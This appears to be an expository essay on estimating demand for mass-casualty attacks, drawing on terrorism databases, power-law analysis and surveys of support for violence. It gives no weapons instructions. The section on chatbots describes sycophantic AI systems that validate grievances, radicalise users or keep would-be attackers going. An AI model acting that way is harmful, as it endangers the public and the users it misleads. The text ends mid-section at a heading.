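# Estimating how many people would attempt mass-casualty attacks, and whether conversational AI could raise the number

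## Motive, attempts and capability as parts of one estimate

A mass-casualty attack is one meant to kill many people, though governments and researchers set the threshold at different numbers of deaths. Such attacks are rare, and some of the kinds that worry analysts most, such as a deliberately started epidemic, have no modern precedent. Counting past cases therefore only partly shows how likely an attack is. Analysts break the question into smaller ones, look for evidence on each and multiply the resulting estimates.

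Some of these smaller questions concern motive and make up the demand side of the estimate: how many people want to attack, how many try and how long they persist. The capability side is how likely someone who tries is to succeed. The researcher Rose Hadshar made much the same distinction in 2022, when she considered whether individuals and small groups might use powerful new technologies to kill on a vast scale. She asked how many actors would be capable of such harm and how many would be willing. She left the first question to experts on the technologies and addressed part of the second by collecting rates of terrorist attacks in various populations.

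Work on AI has mostly focused on capability. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that leading AI companies' safety policies set thresholds for what a model can do, which is a source of risk rather than a measure of it. They add that such analyses often miss how attackers behave.

### The basic equation

Both sides meet in one multiplication:

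Expected harm per year = number of people in a group × share who try in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm if it does

"Expected" here means a statistical average over many years, most of which may pass without an attack. The middle two factors have names in the US Department of Homeland Security's lexicon of risk terms (DHS 2010). It splits the probability of a successful attack into the probability that someone attempts one, a common measure of "threat", and the probability that the attempt succeeds, a common measure of "vulnerability". Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI use nearly the same equation, but multiply the number of attackers by the number of attacks each one makes in a year. That suits cybercrime, their main test case, because one gang can attack many times. Someone planning a mass killing seldom gets a second chance, so the share who try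 is more natural to use.

In an invented example, a group has 10 million people, and one in a million of them attempts an attack each year, which makes 10 attempts. If 2% of attempts succeed and each success kills 50 people, the group carries out an average of 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years, killing an average of 10 people a year.

| Invented case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Successful attacks a year | Expected deaths a year |
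|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 10 |
| Twice the share who try | 20 | 2% | 0.4 | 20 |
| Twice the chance of success | 10 | 4% | 0.4 | 20 |
| Both | 20 | 4% | 0.8 | 40 |

Doubling the share of people who attempt an attack raises the total as much as doubling the chance that an attempt succeeds, so an assessment that covers only the chance of success leaves out an equally important factor.

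Doubling the share of people who try would be easier to detect than doubling their chance of success. Either change would raise the expected number of successful attacks over five years from one to two, a difference that chance alone often produces. But doubling the share who try would also raise the number of attempts over those five years from 50 to 100, and police would have a fair chance of noticing that. The share also has more room to rise, since a 2% chance of success can increase at most fiftyfold, while a share of one in a million could increase by far more. This arithmetic gives no reason to think that the share will rise.

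Splitting an estimate into parts also has drawbacks. Murray and colleagues point out that experts who each judge a narrow piece may have different attacks in mind, in which case the product describes no coherent attack. Uncertainty also accumulates. Suppose an analyst is 90% confident that the share who try lies between a tenth of the best guess and ten times it, and is equally unsure about the chance of success. If the two errors are independent and symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the product runs from about a twenty-sixth of the best guess to 26 times it. Murray and colleagues account for this uncertainty by simulation. They draw a random value from each factor's range, multiply the draws, and repeat until they have a distribution of results.

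Averaging over people who differ in ability and motive can also distort the estimate. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, suggests in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. He argues that someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined temperament and a career to lose, and that such people seldom want to kill large numbers of strangers. He offers reasoning and a few famous exceptions rather than counts, but if he is even roughly right, the equation has to be applied to each group separately.

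In a hypothetical population of 100,000 experts and 10 million other people, each expert has a one-in-10-million chance of attempting an attack in a given year and a 20% chance of succeeding if they try. For everyone else, those chances are one in a million and 0.01%. The experts contribute 0.002 successful attacks a year and everyone else 0.001, for a total of 0.003. An analyst who pooled the two groups and multiplied the total number of attempts by the average person's chance of success would get about 0.021, roughly seven times the correct figure. The pooled estimate is too high because non-experts make nearly all the attempts, and their chance of success is far below the average.

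### Wanting, trying and persisting

The word "intent" covers at least three things. The first is wanting many people to die, which a person may do without acting on it. The second is trying, which means sustained preparation for an attack, whether or not the attack happens. The third is persistence, since a person who has begun may continue for a week or for two years.

Analysts have to choose how much preparation counts as an attempt. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), for example, uses a month of effort as the threshold. The choice doesn't bias the estimate as long as the success rate is based on the same definition. Suppose that in an average year 100 people spend an evening looking into an attack, 10 of them go on to spend a month on it, and 0.2 succeed. The success rate is 0.2% for the group of 100 and 2% for the group of 10, and multiplying either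 rate by the size of its group gives 0.2 successes a year. An analyst who took the 100 from one source and the 2% from another would predict two successes a year, ten times the true figure. This mistake is easy to make because sources on terrorism define attempts in many ways.

Sympathisers and attempts are also measured in different units. The number of sympathisers is a stock, the number of people who hold a view on a given date, which a survey can in principle count, while the number of attempts is a flow, the number of events over a period. Dividing attempts by sympathisers gives a rate. If 10,000 sympathisers make 10 attempts a year, the rate is one attempt per 1,000 person-years, where a person-year is one person observed for one year.

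The stock of sympathisers turns over as people take up violent views and later drop them. If sympathisers in this invented population keep their views for five years on average and their number holds steady, about 2,000 people join and 2,000 leave every year, and roughly one in 200 of those who pass through ever makes an attempt. The same number of extra attempts could come from drawing more people into the stock or from making those already in it more willing to act. Doubling the stock would not necessarily double the number of attempts, since the newcomers may be less committed than the people they join.

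The equation includes persistence in the chance of success rather than as a separate factor. In the first example, the 2% chance could mean that a fifth of those who start are still working after six months, and a tenth of those succeed. If twice as many lasted, the chance of success per attempt would rise to 4% without anyone becoming more skilled. Righetti likewise estimates persistence separately and includes it in the success rate, but notes that the model leaves out the possibility that AI increases motivation.

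Motive therefore also affects the third factor of the equation, which appears to measure only capability. A laboratory trial comparing volunteers with and without an AI system would not settle how large this effect is, because volunteers in a scheduled study have reasons to continue that a solitary attacker lacks. Amodei, who takes the danger very seriously, grants that a process lasting months may require more patience than most disturbed people have, though he considers this flimsy protection.

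### Latent and induced demand

Two terms from economics describe where additional attempts might come from. Latent demand comes from people who already want to cause mass deaths but do not try because it seems too hard. Induced demand comes from people who would not have wanted to attack without some influence, such as conversations with a chatbot.

Transport economists describe demand as "latent" or "induced", and not always consistently. When a government widens a road and traffic grows, planners attribute the growth to latent demand. The KiM Netherlands Institute of Transport Policy Analysis (2014) found much confusion about that concept. "Induced" traffic often means latent demand that has turned into actual trips, so the two words can describe the same drivers before and after the road opens. For violence, it is more useful to separate people who already wanted to carry out an attack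 from people who came to want to.

Physician-induced demand, a concept from health economics, is a closer parallel for the second group. *Competition and physician-induced demand in a healthcare market with regulated price*, a study of health care in Ghana, presents the economist Thomas McGuire's definition. Induced demand is the excess that results when a doctor influences a patient's demand for care against the doctor's own view of the patient's interest, which excludes ordinary advice. The parallel holds for the effect, an adviser changing what someone wants, but not for the cause, because McGuire's doctor earns more from the extra treatment and a chatbot gains nothing from an attack.

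Latent demand matters because it makes the factors in the equation depend on one another. The equation is easiest to use if each factor can change independently, but DHS warns that this may not hold where human choice is involved, because the probability of an event may depend on its consequences. DHS also counts the adversary's capability, alongside intent, in the likelihood of an attempt. Suppose a new tool doubles the chance of success in the first example from 2% to 4%, and five more people a year make an attempt because they hear about the tool and no longer think success is impossible. Attempts would rise from 10 to 15 a year, and successful attacks would triple from 0.2 to 0.6 a year. A calculation that held the share who try constant would show successful attacks only doubling, to 0.4.

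These people respond to how hard an attack seems, which may have little to do with how hard it is. If the tool were useless and the five believed in it anyway, attempts would still rise to 15, but successful attacks would rise only to 0.3, or less if the five were less capable than the others.

Some of the apparent increase in biological attempts may also come from people switching methods. DHS uses the term "threat shifting" for adversaries who respond to an obstacle by changing their target, timing or method, and removing an obstacle can also cause such a shift. A person who attempts a biological attack because it has come to seem feasible might otherwise have used a gun. An estimate of total harm has to subtract the harm that shooting would have caused, unless the estimate covers only biological attacks.

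The distinction between latent and induced demand matters for prevention. Keeping weapons hard to make holds back people who already want to use them. It does much less to counter an influence that makes people want to attack, because they can turn to simpler means. In any single case, though, latent and induced demand are hard to tell apart, because nobody can observe whether the person would have wanted to attack without the influence.

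### How a chatbot could change demand

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that developers first train to predict the next word in large amounts of text and then adjust using people's ratings of its answers. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their views, so the second stage can train the model to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, which is called sycophancy. The model computes each reply from the conversation so far, so a grievance or plan that a user has stated can shape every later reply.

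Conversational AI could add to demand in three ways. It could radicalise someone who had no wish to attack, which is induced demand in the strict sense and increases the number of people who want to attack. It could encourage someone already considering violence, for example by treating a grievance as justified or a plan as reasonable, and so raise the share who try. Or it could keep someone who has begun an attempt from giving up, by offering company and reassurance after a failure. This last effect would appear in the equation as a higher chance of success, and an analyst could easily mistake it for technical help.

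Each of these needs its own evidence. An experiment that shows a chatbot shifting political opinions bears on the first, but it is little evidence about whether a person already collecting weapons would act sooner. Case reports are weak evidence on the first, because they are usually written after the person has come to the attention of police or clinicians, and the conversations may have started long after the wish did. Mother Jones (2026) reported that several mental health and law enforcement leaders who assess threats of violence say high-risk cases involving chatbots are increasing, and one said that more people may be vulnerable than the field had expected. These are experienced observers, but the cases they describe are confidential and the report gives no totals. As more people use chatbots, more people who are already dangerous will use them too, so the number of such cases would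 grow even if the conversations changed nobody's mind.

Chatbots could also prevent attempts. A chatbot could dispute a conspiracy theory, decline to endorse a plan, point the user towards help, or let an angry person talk until the anger passes. If chatbots led to three additional attempts a year in the invented group and talked four of the original ten people out of theirs, the annual total would fall from ten to nine. Someone who saw only the total could not tell that three of the nine were new.

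## Counting attacks, failed plots and unrecorded attempts

Estimates of how many people attempt mass-casualty attacks usually start from lists of past terrorist attacks, known as event databases. Researchers compile these databases mainly from news reports, so the databases cover public violence far better than preparations that never led to an attack. Someone who spent months preparing an attack and then gave up, or whom the police quietly stopped, should count towards an estimate of demand but may not appear in any database.

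### How researchers build the lists

START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, maintains the Global Terrorism Database, which holds more than 200,000 records of attacks worldwide since 1970. According to Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database*, an event qualifies if someone not acting for a state deliberately uses or threatens violence and the event meets at least two of three further conditions. START's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists these as a political, economic, religious or social aim; an intention to coerce or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims; and a setting outside legitimate warfare. Killing a crowd of strangers over a purely personal grudge would usually not qualify.

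Pinkerton, a private security company, recorded the collection's attacks from 1970 to 1997 on index cards, and the cards for 1993 went missing before START received them. START's *Codebook* (2021) reports that when researchers later searched old news reports for that year's attacks, they found sources for only 15% of the estimated total. This is a useful measure of how many attacks are lost when nobody records them at the time. Collection methods also changed in 1998, 2008 and 2012, which may explain part of the rise or fall in recorded attacks around those dates. Funding for new data ran out while staff were collecting the data for 2021, and the published series ends in 2020, before chatbots came into wide use.

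START keeps a second, narrower database of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) plots and attacks by non-state groups and individuals. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 events between 1990 and 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. He could confirm deaths from the agent itself in only 65 of the 284, with a total of 546 deaths, though information is missing for some cases. Biological agents were involved in 28 of the 284. Every biological case since 2011 has involved a toxin, a poison that cannot spread from person to person, so the database contains very little about deliberate epidemics.

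The record also depends on what governments choose to publish. The CBRN database has 24 events in China, and 22 of them date from 1998, when the Chinese government reported a series by a single group. In a companion list of individual perpetrators, 35% operated in the United States. Binder thinks the openness of American courts is a more likely explanation than an unusual number of American plotters.

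### Attacks per million people

Hadshar calculated attack rates from the larger database by dividing the average number of attacks a year in 2010–2019 by population. Her appendices to *How big are risks from non-state actors?* give 10,600 attacks a year among 7.34 billion people, or about one per 700,000 people. For 35 Western countries, they give 274 attacks a year among 906 million people, or about one per 3 million.

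Rates for particular groups vary far more. The rate for Northern Irish nationalists was about 57 attacks a year per million people, roughly 4,000 times the rate for active participants in the US environmental movement. Even the nationalist rate is only one attack per 17,500 person-years, so knowing that someone belongs to the group is almost useless for predicting what they will do.

The rate also depends on the denominator. The same republican attacks come to 57 per million if the group is everyone who identifies as a nationalist, and 262 per million if it is only those who told a survey that they had a lot of sympathy with republican violence. These are also rates of attacks, not attackers. A small paramilitary organisation can carry out dozens of attacks a year, while the attacks of 11 September 2001 (9/11) took 19 hijackers, so "one attack per 3 million people" does not mean "one attacker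 per 3 million people".

Most of these attacks kill nobody. Using the Global Terrorism Database, Righetti reports that about 25% of recorded attacks in Europe and about 11% of those in the United States caused any deaths. If those shares held across the Western countries in 2010–2019, about 30 to 70 of the 274 attacks a year were fatal, or one a year for every 13 million to 30 million people. Attacks that killed many people were even rarer.

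The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, avoids the problem by counting only politically motivated attackers who killed someone. It identified 208 of them in the United States from 1975 to 2025, with 3,577 victims. That is about four killers a year, or roughly one per 70 million person-years. About 56% killed one person, and 73% killed fewer than three. About 56 attackers, including the 19 September 11 hijackers, killed three or more people over the 51 years.

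Counting deaths is useful because they are hard to miss and hard to dispute. Four researchers who separately classified the attackers' ideologies for Cato agreed 95.7% of the time. But a count of killers includes only people who wanted to attack, tried, and succeeded to some degree. It depends on both how many people want to attack and how capable they are, so a fall in the number could mean fewer attempts or better policing.

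### Failed, foiled and abandoned plots

A closer estimate of the number of attempts must also include plots that did not work. Some failed when the attacker acted, as when a bomb did not explode. Others ended earlier because police foiled them or the plotters gave up. START's Global Terrorism Database includes the failed attacks but leaves out the foiled and abandoned plots, because it covers only attacks that were actually under way. The omitted plots are probably a large share of all attempts.

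The CBRN database covers attacks, attempted attacks and plots that ended earlier. The 309 plots make up more than half of its events, and including them can change which groups look most active. Binder lists 22 events each by anti-abortion and right-wing extremists. All 22 of the anti-abortion events were attacks, but only two of the right-wing events were, so counting only attacks makes anti-abortion extremists look eleven times as active.

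Foiled plots are difficult to count consistently. The Cato Institute asks whether an attacker stopped by police just before the act should count the same as one who loses courage at the last moment and is then arrested. The second had already given up, and the first might have done so too if police had not intervened. The number of foiled plots also depends on how hard the police are looking. In the CBRN data, Binder finds that changes in the number of plots that never became attacks seem to follow periods of stronger enforcement.

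Of the 32 CBRN plots that the plotters are known to have abandoned, at least 12 led to a plot with conventional weapons. In one British case in 2016, a couple planned to use poison and then turned to a bomb. Binder suspects that more people who carried out conventional attacks had first considered something more exotic, though he has no evidence of how many. A list of bombings might include such people without recording what they had first considered.

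Many plots never become public. Righetti notes that American state and local police do not have to report an apparently ideological plot that they have dealt with themselves. His example is ricin, a poison found in castor beans. He found about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the specialists he interviewed felt strongly that more than ten people a year intended to use it, which is over 30 times that rate.

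Those specialists were offering a judgement, and "intending" may cover people who never did a month's work towards an attack. But some public evidence suggests that eight is too low. Binder describes a trial database of 71 CBRN crimes without an ideological motive, mostly from 2014 to 2023, and his percentages imply that about 20 involved ricin. If the ricin cases were as concentrated in the United States as the rest, about 12 happened there in roughly a decade, not counting ideological cases. This supports a rate of one or two a year rather than ten, but it includes only cases that reached the public record.

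Unrecorded failures lower the estimated chance that an attempt succeeds, but they don't change the number of successful attacks. If there are 30 times as many attempts as the record shows and the number of successes is right, each attempt is 30 times less likely to succeed than it appears. The number of people who try and fail today still affects how dangerous a future rise in capability would be. Suppose a new tool raised the chance of success to 10% for everyone who tried. With 0.3 attempts a year, there would be one successful attack every 33 years, and with ten attempts a year there would be one every year.

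### Why the average attack misleads

Most attacks kill few people or none, and a handful kill hundreds or thousands. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve, where values cluster around the average as people's heights do.

In the Cato Institute's data, the median number of people murdered per killer is one and the mean is 17. Two attacks, 9/11 and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, account for 88% of the deaths. Without them, 186 killers murdered 430 people, an average of 2.3 each. An analyst who needs a figure for the harm done by a successful attack could defend either 17 or 2.3, but neither describes an attack that is at all likely. Estimating the rate of attacks above a stated number of deaths is safer.

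Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, used data on attacks worldwide since 1968 to show that the frequency of attacks falls with the number of deaths according to a power law, a regular curve with no break between ordinary attacks and extreme ones. This challenged the usual view that the largest attacks were outliers, different in kind from the rest. Models that ignore this pattern would badly underestimate future casualties.

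Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, used the curve to ask how surprising 9/11 was. They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, removed the attack on New York, which killed 2,749 people in their data, and fitted curves to the rest, the largest of which killed about 500. For attacks with at least ten deaths, the power law was approximately:

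Chance that an attack kills at least *x* people ∝ *x*^−1.4

Under this formula, an attack that kills ten times as many people is about 25 times as rare. One deadly attack in 37,000 would be as large as the attack on New York. With 13,274 attacks, the expected number of that size is 0.36, and the chance of at least one is about 30%. Two other curves that fitted the data about equally well gave 11% and 19%, and a more flexible version of the power law gave 35%. An attack of that size was therefore not very unlikely over 40 years, but the data cannot narrow its chance further than 11–35%.

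With an exponent of this size, the distribution has a finite mean but infinite variance, so the average of past attacks can jump whenever a very large one occurs. Clauset and Woodard found an even heavier tail for international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, and the mean for these is infinite in theory. The number of people an attack can kill is limited in practice, but the average still depends almost entirely on the few largest attacks.

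The method treats attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution. In an *Editorial* for the journal that published the study, Paddock (2013) reports that other statisticians questioned that assumption and the choice of model for extreme events. The single global curve also combines different kinds of violence. According to *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009), the power law holds within types of weapon and levels of economic development, but not within regions or tactics. The data contain no attacks with a contagious disease, so extending the curve from bombs to such an attack would be guesswork. Death tolls also don't measure intent, because some people who killed nobody had meant to kill hundreds.

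The chance of even the worst attacks depends heavily on how many attacks there are. Clauset and Woodard forecast the chance that the decade to 2021 would see another attack as large as the 2001 attack on New York. It was 4–12% with 400 deadly attacks a year worldwide, 19–46% with 2,000, and 64–94% with 10,000. The forecasts assume that the share of attacks that are severe stays the same. From 1998 to 2007 that share held steady at about 8%, while the yearly number of deadly attacks varied twentyfold.

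### Waves and imitation

Much of that twentyfold increase, from 180 deadly attacks in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, came from the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Terrorism comes in waves as conflicts or movements attract people and later lose their influence. Righetti cites figures from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, showing that jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s. People inspired by the movement but unconnected to any group carried out half of them.

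CBRN attacks show the same pattern on a smaller scale. Binder attributes each of three surges to a single organisation: the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, in 2014–2017. Since 2021, every recorded attack has taken place in Ukraine or Russia. Because attacks are so concentrated, very few years have a count close to the long-run average.

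Imitation can produce waves of attacks without any organisation. Righetti cites research suggesting that news coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to more of them, and he thinks one widely reported biological attack could inspire several attempts. However, the COVID-19 pandemic apparently did not make the Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons, despite the publicity about the danger, though this is weak evidence about people acting alone.

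Attacks come in waves, so it is risky to project any single decade forward. Hadshar's rates for 2010–2019 include the Islamic State's rise and fall, and a quieter decade might have given a much lower figure for the West. Waves also make an effect of AI harder to detect. Jihadist attacks in the West at least tripled before modern chatbots existed, so a tripling today would not by itself suggest that chatbots were involved.

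Even decades of data may not be enough to detect a trend. The Cato Institute tested whether fatal political attacks in the United States had become more frequent since 1975. Its best estimate was a rise of about 7% every three years, which was not statistically significant, and Cato concludes that such killings are not increasing. But growth at that rate would nearly triple the number of attacks over the whole period, and the data are too sparse and uneven for anyone to distinguish such an increase from no change.

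### What two events in 30 years can show

The problem is worst for the rarest attacks. Righetti treats attempts at epidemic attacks as occurring twice per 30 years, after weighing past cases that might have become such attacks, which itself took many steps of judgement. Even if the count of two is exactly right, it is a poor guide to the underlying rate, because chance could have produced two events from a much lower or much higher rate.

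If events occur independently at a constant rate, the number in a fixed period follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number is λ, the chance of seeing exactly *k* events is:

P(*k*) = e^−λ × λ^*k* / *k*!

A standard 95% confidence interval excludes values of λ that would make the observed count too unlikely. Two or more events would have a 2.5% chance at the lower limit, λ = 0.24, and two or fewer would have a 2.5% chance at the upper limit, λ = 7.2. Two events in 30 years are therefore compatible with average rates from one every 124 years to one every four years, a thirtyfold range.

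| Events seen in 30 years | 95% interval for the expected number | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 | no limit |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 220 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 | 30 |
| 4 | 1.1 to 10.2 | 9 |
| 20 | 12.2 to 30.9 | 2.5 |

Seeing no events would not rule out a rate of one every eight or nine years. Narrowing the range to a factor of 2.5 would require about 20 events. At two events per 30 years, that would take 300 years, and the rate would certainly change in that time.

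The thirtyfold range accounts only for chance. If one careful analyst would count one event in the record and another would count four, the range runs from 0.03 to 10.2, or about four hundredfold. Unrecorded attempts would raise the upper end further. Attempts that come in waves also widen the range, because two attempts by the same movement are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

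## From violent opinions to violent acts

A second way to estimate demand starts with opinions instead of attacks. An analyst estimates how many people hold a view that could justify mass killing, then multiplies by the share who act on it in a year. The method can cover attacks with almost no precedent, because the analyst can estimate that share from better-documented movements. But both numbers are hard to measure for beliefs this extreme.

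### The two-pyramid model

After 9/11, several researchers described radicalisation as a series of stages in which a person develops a grievance, comes to believe that violence is justified and finally acts. The psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017), in *Understanding Political Radicalization*, object that such models treat the step from belief to action as just one more stage. They instead model opinion and action as two separate pyramids.

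| Level | Opinion pyramid | Action pyramid |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Feel a personal duty to use violence | Break the law by attacking civilians |
| Third | Think violence for the cause is justified | Break the law for the cause |
| Second | Believe in the cause but don't justify violence | Support the cause by legal means |
| Base | Don't care about the cause | Do nothing |

People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone at the top of one may be at the base of the other.

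The main reason to separate radical opinion from radical action is that far more people hold radical opinions than act on them. McCauley and Moskalenko cite polls in which at least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. They convert this to about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps hundreds who took part in jihadist action, so about 99% of those with radical opinions never act. They also cite similar gaps found by psychologists, including a study in which about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts and 5% had ever attempted suicide.

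The 1% who act are a cumulative total, not an annual rate. If those few hundred people became active over 20 years, the rate would be about one in 2,000 a year.

Some people also act without first holding violent opinions, so an estimate that starts with people who hold such opinions misses them. They follow a friend or relative into a group, or want revenge, status or an escape from their own problems, and may adopt the ideology later or never.

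Lone attackers are the hardest case for the model, because no group draws them in and their opinions may seem to lead straight to violence. McCauley and Moskalenko answer that many lone attackers resemble school attackers and assassins, who tend to be isolated and depressed and to have a grievance, so the cause they claim to act for may explain little of their violence. But they concede that a second type, socially connected people with unusually strong sympathy for victims of injustice, challenges the model. McCauley (2020), in *The ABC Model*, notes that a rival theory also distinguishes opinion from action.

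McCauley and Moskalenko add that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people act. If so, some of the 99% who don't act would do so if they could, and the share of people who go from opinion to action partly reflects capability, even though analysts use it to measure willingness to act.

### What surveys of support for violence measure

Published surveys have put the share of Americans who support political violence anywhere between 8% and 40%. *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues, 2022) attributes much of the reported support to vague questions and inattentive respondents. One common question asks how much a party's use of violence is justified, without defining violence. Respondents choose from five answers, and researchers count every answer except "not at all" as support. Someone who picks at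 random therefore has an 80% chance of being counted as a supporter. If nobody supported violence but 31% of respondents answered at random, the survey would report about 25% support.

Westwood and colleagues ran four experiments in 2021 with about 4,900 Democrats and Republicans. In three of them, people read a news story about a specific attack, then had to name the state where it happened. The researchers counted those who could not as disengaged.

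| Political attack in the story | Respondents | Disengaged | All who called it justified | Engaged who did | Disengaged who did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a car at opponents | 1,002 | 31% | 21% | 12% | 38% |
| Murder | 1,023 | 19% | 10% | 4% | 34% |
| Murder, different survey panel | 1,863 | 19% | 10% | 6% | 28% |

No more than about 3% of engaged respondents said they supported the killer's actions when they could also choose a neutral answer. At least 97% wanted the killer charged. In the fourth experiment, respondents proposed a sentence for a man convicted of a political crime. When the crime was murder, 2.6% of the engaged group chose community service. The team's median estimate of support was 2.9%, compared with 18.5% in earlier surveys.

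Excluding disengaged respondents could also remove real supporters, if people with violent views tend to skim surveys. Westwood and colleagues tested how much this might matter. In the larger murder study, their 95% interval for support was 1.8–4.2%, but the interval widened to 0.9–25% if the disengaged could hold any view. Under assumptions they call generous, support was at most 6.9%. The low figures therefore depend partly on a judgement about people who did not take in what they were reading. Kalmoe and Mason, who developed the question that the team criticised, replied that both sides' results link violent views to party politics and not only to general aggressiveness. Their reply addresses why people hold such views more than how many people do.

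Totals in more recent surveys also vary widely with the question asked. For *Views on democracy and political violence in the United States in 2025*, Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 8,248 adults in mid-2025. They found that 35.6% thought violence was usually or always justified for at least one of 20 political aims, up from 32.3% a year earlier. Only 2.5% said so about violence "in general". The list of aims included reinforcing the police and stopping illegal immigration, which may have led some people to think of lawful force.

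In the same survey, 1.8% said they were very or completely willing to kill someone for a political aim. That would be 4.5 million of the roughly 250 million American adults, while the Cato Institute's count of political killers averages about four a year. Two of the question's four answers counted as willing, so 3.6% of respondents clicking at random would have been enough to produce the whole 1.8%. The survey used a carefully recruited panel, and there is no evidence that this happened, but a share this small could easily be mostly errors.

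The political scientist Ryan Kennedy used an AI interviewer to ask people what they had meant by their survey answers about political violence. Most "yes" answers came from misunderstandings, according to *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), published by IDEA, his institute at Ohio State University. Some respondents had taken "force" to mean legal pressure. The follow-up questions may also have changed some minds, since answers became more polarised after clarification. Surveys that name a specific act tend to find low support. Dartmouth's *Americans Support Democratic Norms, Elected Officials Don't* (2024) reports 3% support for political assault and 1.7% for murder.

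Wording makes a similar difference in surveys of particular groups. Using polls of British Muslims from 2015 and 2016, the appendices to *How big are risks from non-state actors?* estimate that about 762,000 sympathised with violence by groups protecting their religion, 127,000 with suicide bombing, and 66,000 with people who commit terrorist acts. The estimated share of sympathisers who go on to act violently would therefore differ up to twelvefold depending on which figure is used.

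### The wish for general destruction

Support for political violence is also a poor measure of the wish to kill people indiscriminately. Research on the "need for chaos" measures something closer to that wish. Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023), in *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, define this need as a desire to destroy the existing order and begin again. They argue that it arises when people who crave status feel that society has pushed them aside.

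One survey scale asks people how far they agree with seven statements, such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". In a sample of 1,004 Americans, the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most people scored near the bottom and a small minority scored near the top. In several surveys, people with higher scores were more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians of both parties. These surveys did not measure whether they were more likely to commit violence.

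*Some people just want to watch the world burn*, by Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, reports how 12,250 people in four countries responded to the seven statements. One statement describes fantasising about a natural disaster that kills most of humanity so that a small group can start again. A "high chaos" group averaged about six out of seven across the statements. It made up 5% of the sample in the United States, 3% in Britain, 10% in Canada and 8% in Australia. Another 8–13% were "rebuilders", who wanted to tear down institutions but showed less interest in destruction for its own sake.

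Taken literally, the American figure means more than 12 million adults, but some respondents may have agreed with every statement regardless of what it said. Agreement with any of the seven statements indicates a need for chaos, so anyone who agreed with all of them would join the high-chaos group. Petersen and colleagues added two statements with the opposite wording and found a similar overall distribution, which supports the scale as a whole but is weaker evidence about the few per cent at the top. The differences between countries may also reflect how polling companies recruit people, because one company surveyed the two countries with low figures and another surveyed the two with high figures.

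Even a sincere answer doesn't show an intention to kill. Imagining a natural disaster is different from wanting to cause one, and none of the statements is about what the respondent would do. The studies provide useful evidence that some people feel hostile to society as a whole, and of who those people tend to be, but they cannot show how many people would attempt a mass-casualty attack.

### A belief-based estimate for epidemic attacks

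Righetti uses the method to estimate how many Americans try to cause an epidemic each year. He starts with apocalyptic, misanthropic and radical environmentalist beliefs, which in their extreme versions could justify causing an epidemic. Because there are no good surveys of these groups, he compares the size of their online forums and how often people search for the topics with the same figures for mainstream environmentalism and the far right. He estimates that about 450,000 Americans hold such beliefs, with a range of 100,000 to 1 million. These people might tell a pollster that they support a pandemic to punish humanity, but most would never act.

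To estimate how many people with violent opinions would act on them, he calculates conversion rates for three better-documented movements. For each, he divides the number of people who endorse an extreme view by the number of crimes a year and, separately, by the number of deadly or terrorist acts.

| | US jihadists | US far right | UK environmental activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who endorse the extreme view | 185,000 | 452,000 | 455,000 |
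| Crimes counted | Joining a foreign jihadist group | Attacks and plots | Charges linked to Extinction Rebellion protests |
| Crimes a year | 29 | 20 | 549 |
| Crimes per person per year | 1 in 6,300 | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 830 |
| Terrorist attacks or killings a year | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Attacks or killings per person per year | 1 in 116,000 | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 4.6 million |

From these, he estimates that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 extremists act violently each year. He then combines five uncertain factors in his funnel.

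| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 210 million Americans who hold a relevant belief | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Share of believers who endorse an extreme version | 2% | 8% |
| Multiplier, because these beliefs are more extreme to begin with | 1 | 4 |
| Extremists who act each year | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Share of attempts that aim at an epidemic | 10% | 50% |

Multiplying all the low values gives 0.00035 attempts a year, and multiplying all the high values gives 28. Such combinations are unlikely, so Righetti runs a simulation, which gives medians of 330,000 believers, 27,000 extremists and 0.1 attempts a year. The 90% interval for attempts is about 0.006 to 1.7. The midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale gives nearly the same result:

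330,000 × 4% × 2 × 1/60,000 × 22% ≈ 0.1 attempts a year

The mean is 0.46 attempts a year, more than four times the median, because a few simulated cases have very high rates. A calculation of expected deaths should use the mean, which amounts to about one attempt every two years, compared with one every ten for the median. Righetti points out that only about 20 million Americans, non-experts with degrees in science or engineering, could conceivably carry out such an attack. Counting only them reduces his median to about 0.01 attempts a year, if they are as likely as everyone else to hold the beliefs and act on them.

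### The weakest steps

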